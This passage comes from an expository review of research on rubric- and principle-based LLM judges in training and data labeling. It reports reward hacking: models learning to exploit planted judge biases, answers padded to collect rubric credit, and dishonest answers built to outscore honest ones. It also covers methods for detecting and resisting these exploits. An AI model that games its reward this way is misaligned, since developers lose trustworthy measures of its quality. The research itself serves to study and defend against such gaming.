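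The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the prompt for one option, "Nerdy", called for a playful mentor who doesn't take himself too seriously. "Nerdy" responses were 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT.

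The prompt explained some of this. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were.

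Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Model outputs had also gone into later training data. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. The company found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

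OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talking about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

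OpenAI doesn't say what produced the reward. It may have come from a judge applying a written principle, from a reward model trained on people's ratings, or from something else. The case is evidence of how an error in a reward spreads, but it doesn't show that a principle caused the error. It also differs from principle B because testing against a gold set could have found no misfires. An expert who saw a single playful answer with a goblin in it might well have preferred it. The fault appeared only when the same metaphor turned up in thousands of answers.

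The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is also indirect, because the company tracked two rates that rose together. Zhao, Wu and colleagues reproduced this kind of spread in a controlled experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned two small open models on answers containing the word "goblin", always under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B then used the word in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%.

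How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When that prompt was "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under other prompts, so the habit mostly stayed with the training prompt. Earlier training under the model's default prompt made later habits spread more widely. This might help explain why OpenAI's goblin habit spread beyond one personality, but Zhao and colleagues taught the word by example instead of rewarding it, so the comparison is loose. They also limited the spread by mixing the original model's ordinary answers into the fine-tuning data. Qwen's rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

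Errors can also enter a dataset after the judge has finished. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Research findings based on machine labels

Researchers also use language models to label texts for statistical studies, with a codebook or rubric as the rule. In these studies, the damage is a wrong finding rather than a badly trained model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that even random errors weaken the associations a study finds, and that systematic errors can push the results in a particular direction.

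In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug. Three annotators labeled 10,000 patient records. In the simulation, the new drug multiplied the odds of a reaction by 2.7, a coefficient of 1.0 in the statistical model.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy (%) | Estimated coefficient | Estimated change in the odds |
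|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0 | 0.62 | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6 | 0.37 | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8 | 1.43 | × 4.2 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the drug's true safety, though only slightly closer than the third. The two more accurate annotators had almost the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous.

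Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with labels from eight language models. The first was a trial of a reading program with 5,494 first- and second-grade students. The program had an effect of 0.44 when humans scored the students' essays, and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did. Random scoring errors could explain some of this shortfall. Agreement with the human raters was a poor guide to how close a model's result came to the original effect. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but Gemma-3-27B came closest to the original effect with a correlation of 0.65.

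The second study examined whether Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news more often than it connects them with bad news. The crowdworkers' original labels indicated that it does, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from two of the eight models reversed the finding. One of the two, Gemma-3-27B, disagreed on half of the news items with GPT-OSS-120B, whose labels had reproduced the original result. The crowdworkers may have made systematic errors too, so the reversal shows only that the conclusion depends on who labels the text.

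In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 language models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and small models about half the time. The most common mistake was missing a real effect. The risk fell as accuracy rose, so today's stronger models would probably do better, but even highly accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

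A few human labels protected better against false discoveries than many machine labels. Baumann and colleagues found false effects about 10% of the time with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and machine labels without correcting for the models' errors. Statistical corrections reduced false discoveries but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

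## What happens when a model is trained against the rule

Labeling functions usually vote on a fixed pool of examples, so a rule that misfires on 1% of the pool will keep misfiring on 1% of it. Reinforcement learning changes the outputs that the rule scores. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that score high by mistake, so a rare misfire can become common.

### How a misfire spreads

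Most of the studies below train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers have some feature that the judge rewards by mistake, and each training step multiplies the odds of this feature by 1.05. After about 94 steps, half of the answers have it, and after about 188 steps, 99% do. A developer who had checked the judge on the original answers would have seen the mistake in only 1% of them.

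Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise mostly averages out, as random labeling errors do. Bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length or a flattering tone. An answer with a true quality of 0.5 that gains 0.2 from bias beats a plainer answer with a true quality of 0.6. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while the average true quality stays level or falls.

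Nobody can observe these terms separately in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues planted a bias by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on medical conversations, with one planted bias per run. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

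The model began exploiting a bias sooner when early answers with the feature also tended to be good, probably because rewards for good work reinforced the feature too. The order in which the three biases were exploited fits this explanation on both tasks, though that is only six runs. A planted bias could also do large damage. Training without one raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

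### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that nobody had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the answers with the same rubrics.

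To measure how much of the model's progress was real, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts at checks 25 steps apart. A newly credited criterion is one that the judge marks as met now but didn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

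| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. The exploitation rate rose similarly in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model.

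The rate may overstate how much the model was learning to exploit the judge. If the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a criterion, each change from "no" to "yes" counts as new credit, and such changes make up more of the total once real progress slows. But HealthBench scores, which used a different judge and rubrics, also suggest that the weak judge did harm. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

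A test on a fixed set of answers by older models barely predicted this difference. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 agreement with human experts was about 75 and GPT-OSS-120B's was about 80, a gap of only four to six points. During training, however, the whole panel rejected about seven times as many of GPT-4o-mini's credits as of GPT-OSS-120B's. Some of the rejected credits may have been correct, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

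The judges made three main kinds of mistake:

- They gave full credit for part of a requirement, such as one of two facts that a criterion asked for (36.0% of cases).
- They credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation (34.6%).
- They accepted a related idea or a general match in topic instead of the specific claim (29.4%).

These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. Training apparently made existing kinds of misfires more common instead of producing new ones. Language models sorted the 53,447 cases, so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

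*MetaRubric* tests directly whether judges credit missing content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers to remove everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before the edit, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. During training with either judge, the reward rose while scores from a stronger panel fell.

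One scoring mistake can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.5. Training makes the first answer more likely because it scored above average. If 0.2 of its score was for content it doesn't contain, its correct score is 0.4 and the correct average is 0.45, so training should have made it less likely.

To leave less room for exploitation, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a program check any criterion that allows an exact check.

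### When the rubric leaves something out

The rubrics themselves had a specification error, which better judging wouldn't have fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

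The table shows the average ratings that the panel gave without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that check whether something is present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. An extra sentence could therefore earn points but would rarely lose any. It is also easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

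The model changed as we would expect from these weights. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers met more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. The extra errors seem to have come mainly from the larger number of claims.

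HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on errors and unwanted content. When the panel rated answers to HealthBench prompts without the rubrics, the trained model's overall rating was 0.24 points below the original's, compared with 1.02 points on the researchers' own prompts. This fits the researchers' explanation, although the two sets of prompts also differed. The trained model's higher HealthBench score also comes from a rubric, so it doesn't prove that the model's answers were better overall.

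However, the judges without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favored the original model, and different ones might have produced a smaller majority.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The panel consists of language models and may share blind spots with the training judges. Their analysis of the rubrics shows a correlation, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. They also trained each configuration only once.

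### Deciding when to stop

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer can stop there. The developer can't find that point from the training judge's score, because the score often keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Asking three frontier models to check every criterion would show where quality peaks, but it costs far more than using the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have the model write ten answers to each question. They then compute the probability that the model assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

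gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the model learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

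Stopping at the gap's best point had a modest benefit. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, it lost at most 0.13% in panel score across three model sizes, while stopping at the training judge's highest score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap also can't measure what a rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the gap kept improving until the end of the medical run, even though that run produced the long answers that the panel judged unfavorably without the rubric.

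Training logs can also help show when a model began exploiting a bias in its scoring. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a possible bias and searches for the step at which exploitation began. The agent was given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. The best version placed the start within the researchers' reference range in four of the six runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three runs. Each run had only one planted bias, and several at once would probably be harder to separate.

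### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to slow the decline instead of detecting it. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without any remedy, the medical score Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72%.

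Their remedy is to leave out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, while always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge grades the whole rubric in one call anyway, so dropping criteria requires no extra calls.

Random omission makes it less reliable to win on a single criterion. Suppose answer A beats the group's average by 3 points, all on one criterion, while answer B beats it by 1 point on each of three criteria. If half of the criteria drop out, both answers lead by 1.5 points on average. But A's lead is either 3 or 0, while B's is usually 1 or 2. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the variance of the lead is

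variance = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

When f is 0.5, this is 2.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

The table shows Sonnet's scores in percent. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

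| Field | Model size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

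Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the 8B model scored about ten points higher at its peak without dropout than it did late in training with half of the criteria dropped. Stopping at that peak would have worked better, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when quality peaks.

The medical gains are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1 late in training. That 3.1-point difference is larger than any medical gain in the table, and the lower score is no better than the score without dropout. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points on science are more convincing, though each comes from a single run.

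Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria generally worked best. At 60%, the 8B medical model did slightly worse than with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

When a rubric states the same requirement twice, dropping one copy changes little. With independent 50% dropout, both copies disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both disappear half of the time. This raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, shrinks to about 0.9 points when both runs of each method are included.

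### Changing the rubric during training

Dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. A developer can look for missing criteria before training, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *RubricArmor*, or add criteria as the model's answers change.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) takes the second approach. At each step, o3-mini compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new weighted criteria. This adds about eight criteria per prompt to the human-written ones. The comparison can reveal both new faults and good qualities that the original rubric didn't reward.

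In the best-known result, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, rose from 46.4% with fixed human rubrics to 55.0%. After a correction for answer length, the same model's win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, where longer answers get no extra credit, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The method seems to help, but longer answers probably account for much of the uncorrected gain on AlpacaEval.

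A later study tested this method on two versions of a Qwen2.5 model and found more mixed results. Compared with a fixed rubric, the method raised scores on Arena-Hard but lowered them on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions. The study, *CARE* (Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution), is unrelated to the method of the same name for combining judges.

The researchers' own method compares the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the answer seems to satisfy a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a ban. Any answer that breaks a ban gets a reward of zero, whatever its other strengths. If the judge finds no such exploit, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

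With a fixed rubric, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With the researchers' method, the win rate was still improving at step 300 and reached 47%.

The method needed a reference answer to work well. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. Without one, the part of the method that repairs exploited criteria scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 for a fixed rubric. A mistaken ban is especially harmful because it gives good answers a reward of zero.

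Other systems limit how a rubric can change. Chen and colleagues describe DR Tulu, a system for training research assistants that adds negative rules for exploits as they appear during training. *MetaRubric* revises criteria between stages of training and accepts new wording only if it keeps the original meaning and agrees better with reference judgments on separate cases. Without these conditions, the revisions could gradually redefine success as whatever the model already does.

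*MetaRubric* also changes how the judge gives credit. The judge scores whether an answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and the answer gets the lowest of the three scores. Together with the other changes, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed judge. The gain on HealthBench's hard questions was about 3 points.

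Updating rubrics during training also produces more rules than experts can read. Rezaei and colleagues made three passes through 3,364 training prompts. In each pass, o3-mini wrote about eight new criteria per prompt, which comes to roughly 80,000 in total. An expert who spent one minute on each would need more than 1,300 hours to check them.

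## Checking a principle before and after it is used at scale

Even a single principle is hard to check if it seldom goes wrong. Suppose a principle decides 1 case in 1,000 wrongly. The chance that a random gold set of 500 cases contains no errors is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the expert would probably find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the expert would need about 3,000 cases, which would take 96 hours at the attorneys' pace. Over a million cases, the principle would decide about 1,000 wrongly.

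A sample with no misfires only puts an upper limit on how often a principle misfires. If an expert finds none in n random cases, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 500 cases the limit is 0.6%, which still allows up to 6,000 wrong verdicts in a million.

A gold set also needs enough bad outputs to show whether a judge can catch them. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a test in which 14 language models checked one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most of them recognized over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If 95% of the outputs in a gold set are good, a judge with those rates agrees with the expert on about 92% of cases, while approving everything would score 95%. If half of the outputs are bad, the judge's agreement drops to about 60%.

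### Looking where misfires are likely

An expert can find misfires with much less reading by choosing cases where they are likely. One way is to run the judge with and without the principle and read only the cases where the verdict changes. These will include every case where the principle causes the judge to choose the wrong response.

Suppose the principle changes 2% of verdicts, and these changed verdicts include 80% of the misfires. Then 4% of the changed verdicts are misfires, and an expert who reads about 75 changed verdicts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one misfire. In a trial run of 10,000 cases, the expert could read all 200 changed verdicts in 6.4 hours and would find about eight misfires. If the expert spent the same time reading random cases, they would probably find none. The extra run would cost about $8 with a cheap judge such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

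The 2% and 80% are only illustrative. The method also misses errors that the judge would have made anyway. For example, a judge already biased toward fluent answers may approve the false 60-day return promise even without the vague rubric.

Another way is to read the cases on which judges disagree, as He and colleagues did when they used vote entropy to choose utterances for their tutoring experts. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used disagreement to repair content moderation rules at Cisco. They wrote a separate constitution for each category of harmful content, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or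 rejects it, and the models then label the same test set again to check that the edit worked and broke nothing else.

Pairs of models given a one-paragraph definition disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations not used in the editing. With the full constitution, frontier models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, a reduction of up to 57 times. The finished constitution is also longer than the paragraph, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the disagreement-driven edits from the effect of length. Models can also agree on a wrong ruling, so these rates don't measure accuracy.

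Long rules also make it harder for people to agree on labels for the gold set. When three people applied the full constitution for nonviolent crime, they failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. Some annotators had put a conversation in a neighboring category instead of deciding whether it counted as nonviolent crime.

### Auditing a rubric as a measuring instrument

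Because the same judge gives different scores when the rubric changes, Roy and colleagues treat a rubric as a measuring instrument. Their framework, PReMISE, audits four properties:

- Structure: three language models check whether each criterion covers a single behavior, avoids contradicting itself, depends only on material the judge can see, is concrete and has clear limits.
- Reliability: several judges score the same responses, one judge repeats its scoring, and further runs use paraphrased criteria.
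- Fit with preferences: a judge with the rubric predicts which of two responses people preferred.
- Resistance to gaming: one model writes 500 answers per criterion that aim for a high score while defeating the criterion's purpose. A second model scores them from 0 to 10, and a third decides whether those scoring 7 or more are real exploits. The fool rate is the share of all 500 that succeed.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from five published methods and from their own, PReMISE. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from human preferences, while AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. PReMISE uses a language model to list the qualities that separate preferred responses from rejected ones, then merges similar qualities into about 20 criteria. The last two rows of the table show the PReMISE rubric after two kinds of repair.

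| Rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Preferences predicted (%) | Fool rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5 | 51.7 |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2 | 50.2 |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1 | 43.9 |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2 | 33.0 |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| PReMISE, criteria selected | 3.83 | 0.50 | 68.6 | 43.2 |
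| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 4.39 | 0.52 | 64.9 | 36.0 |

No source was best on every measure, and agreement between judges was a poor predictor of how well criteria resisted exploitation. Judges agreed more about Inverse CAI's criteria than about most others, yet those criteria were the easiest to exploit. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate. However, its criteria are so narrow that on one data set only 3% of them applied to a typical prompt, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

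The first repair drops criteria that don't tend to favor the preferred response. Length, for example, distinguishes many pairs of responses, but the longer one may be preferred only about half the time. Selecting criteria this way raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, but judges with no rubric did about as well. Excluding one setup in which a judge often refused to answer without a rubric, accuracy averaged 68.7% with no rubric and 68.5% with the selected criteria. The original rubric had made the judges less accurate, and selection mostly reversed that loss. A developer who compared only the two versions of the rubric would not have found this out.

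The second repair rewrites criteria. A language model receives examples of a criterion's failures and applies edits from a fixed list of seven, such as capping the score or naming things that earn no credit. One of the published examples goes roughly like this:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The response shows strong reasoning and logical thinking. Deeper analysis earns a higher score. | The response names its assumptions, including unstated ones, and shows each step toward a conclusion that the premises support. Score from 1 to 5, but no higher than 2 if a step contradicts a premise or the conclusion doesn't follow. |

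An answer can imitate "deeper analysis" with length and technical vocabulary. The rewritten version gives the judge something to look for and stops good style from making up for a broken argument. Rewriting cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a test of 42 answers, people confirmed only 16 of the 22 exploits that the checking model flagged. The rewritten rubric predicted preferences no better than the original, and it was still less accurate than using no rubric.

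### Attacking a rubric before training does

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a dishonest answer can score at least as high as an honest one under a rubric written by a language model. Each of the 169 tasks supplies a few documents and demands a conclusion they don't support, so an honest answer has to point out the gap. A certificate, which the model writing the rubric never sees, lists the claims the evidence allows. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score it can, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades that answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if Opus 5's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, now acting as verifier, finds that its answer violates the certificate.

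One task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents reported no prevention trials. Under a rubric written by Claude Sonnet, the absence of trials justified an answer of 0.0%. The attack gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents support no estimate, scored 36.

On 150 tasks, the failure rates of eleven models' rubrics ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, which the researchers chose because at least two of three reference models had failed them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on these hard tasks. A rubric can therefore block these attacks if its author already knows the limits of the evidence.

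Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, the failure rate fell from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance. Checking one rubric also reveals little about the next one from the same model. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks some of the rubrics failed and others did not.

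The failure rates depend heavily on the verifier. When Qin and colleagues kept one set of rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked for violations, the failure rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two flagged every attack that Opus 5 flagged, so they were stricter, but the study can't show which was most accurate. The benchmark also includes 48 answerable tasks, because a useless rubric that rewarded every refusal would resist all of these attacks.

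*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to repair a rubric before training begins. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A separate judge confirms the fault, and a repair model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds.

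The table shows how often the resulting rubrics scored the better of two responses higher, averaged over nine test sets.

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1 |
| Revised after a model described possible faults | 71.7 |
| Revised after a model wrote ordinary answers that met the criteria | 72.8 |
| Revised after confirmed attacks | 77.1 |

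Asking a model to criticize its own rubric barely helped. Revising the rubric using bad answers that had earned full marks helped more. On one benchmark, this raised the average number of criteria only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66. The gain depends on the model that writes the rubric. On the same benchmark, it was 11.5 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but only 0.9 for GLM-5.1, which started with a much higher score.

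Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with the rubrics, and their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next best method. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the next best method was only 0.3 points. They didn't directly measure whether the models exploited the rubrics less.

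### Testing published specifications

A constitution for a general assistant covers far more situations than a rubric, so researchers have to search for the ones that expose its faults. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set one value against another. In one request, the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus rated how strongly each answer favored each value, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the spread of these ratings to measure how much the models disagreed.

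The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five failed together in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. At those rates, a reader would have to check about 30 high-disagreement scenarios, or about 430 low-disagreement ones, for a 95% chance of seeing such a failure.

Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided by majority vote what counted as a failure, with only moderate agreement (kappa 0.42). Some of their disagreements point to gaps in the Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One model approved the answer because it contained nothing false, while another judged the omissions a breach of factual accuracy. The Spec apparently left unclear whether an omission can be such a breach.

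In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that models' behavior is indirect evidence about a specification. Five models may all break a clear rule because of how their developer trained them. If every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, the contradiction produces no disagreement.

Their system, VeriSpec, examines the text of the Model Spec instead. It splits the document into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies, what it requires, and the examples and exceptions needed to interpret it. Comparing every pair would take over 80,000 checks, so the system sorts related rules with the same level of authority into 32 groups. A language model then looks for contradictions within each group. For each one, it must describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why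 no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

VeriSpec reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five, at a cost of $11.12 each. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. At that price, checking for contradictions is worth doing before any training run. But nobody knows how many the system missed, and a consistent document can still give bad instructions.

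In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of requests, rather than single prompts, that lead a model to break its principles. They tested seven models against 12 principles drawn from Claude's constitution. One category, requests in Chinese for a list of future technological developments, was much more likely to produce predictions of AI supremacy. Both of their search methods found categories that led to worse behavior than those found by random sampling with the same number of requests. The study tested models' behavior, not the wording of the principles, but a developer could plausibly use the same search to find categories in which a judge makes mistakes.

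### Criteria that change as experts grade

These checks all assume that the expert already knows what she wants. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers kept changing their criteria as they graded outputs, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they cared about. The paper calls this criteria drift. A real output can raise a question that the expert hadn't considered when she wrote her rule, so she couldn't have checked the rule against it beforehand. Changing the prompt or the underlying model can start this drift again, because it produces new kinds of output.

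*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern but cautions that experts may be either discovering what they really want or reacting to peculiarities of the few outputs in front of them. If three answers in a row are too long, a criterion about length can seem more important than it is. Trying the revised rule on fresh outputs can help show which is happening. The expert also has to regrade the gold set under the revised rule.

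### A staged procedure

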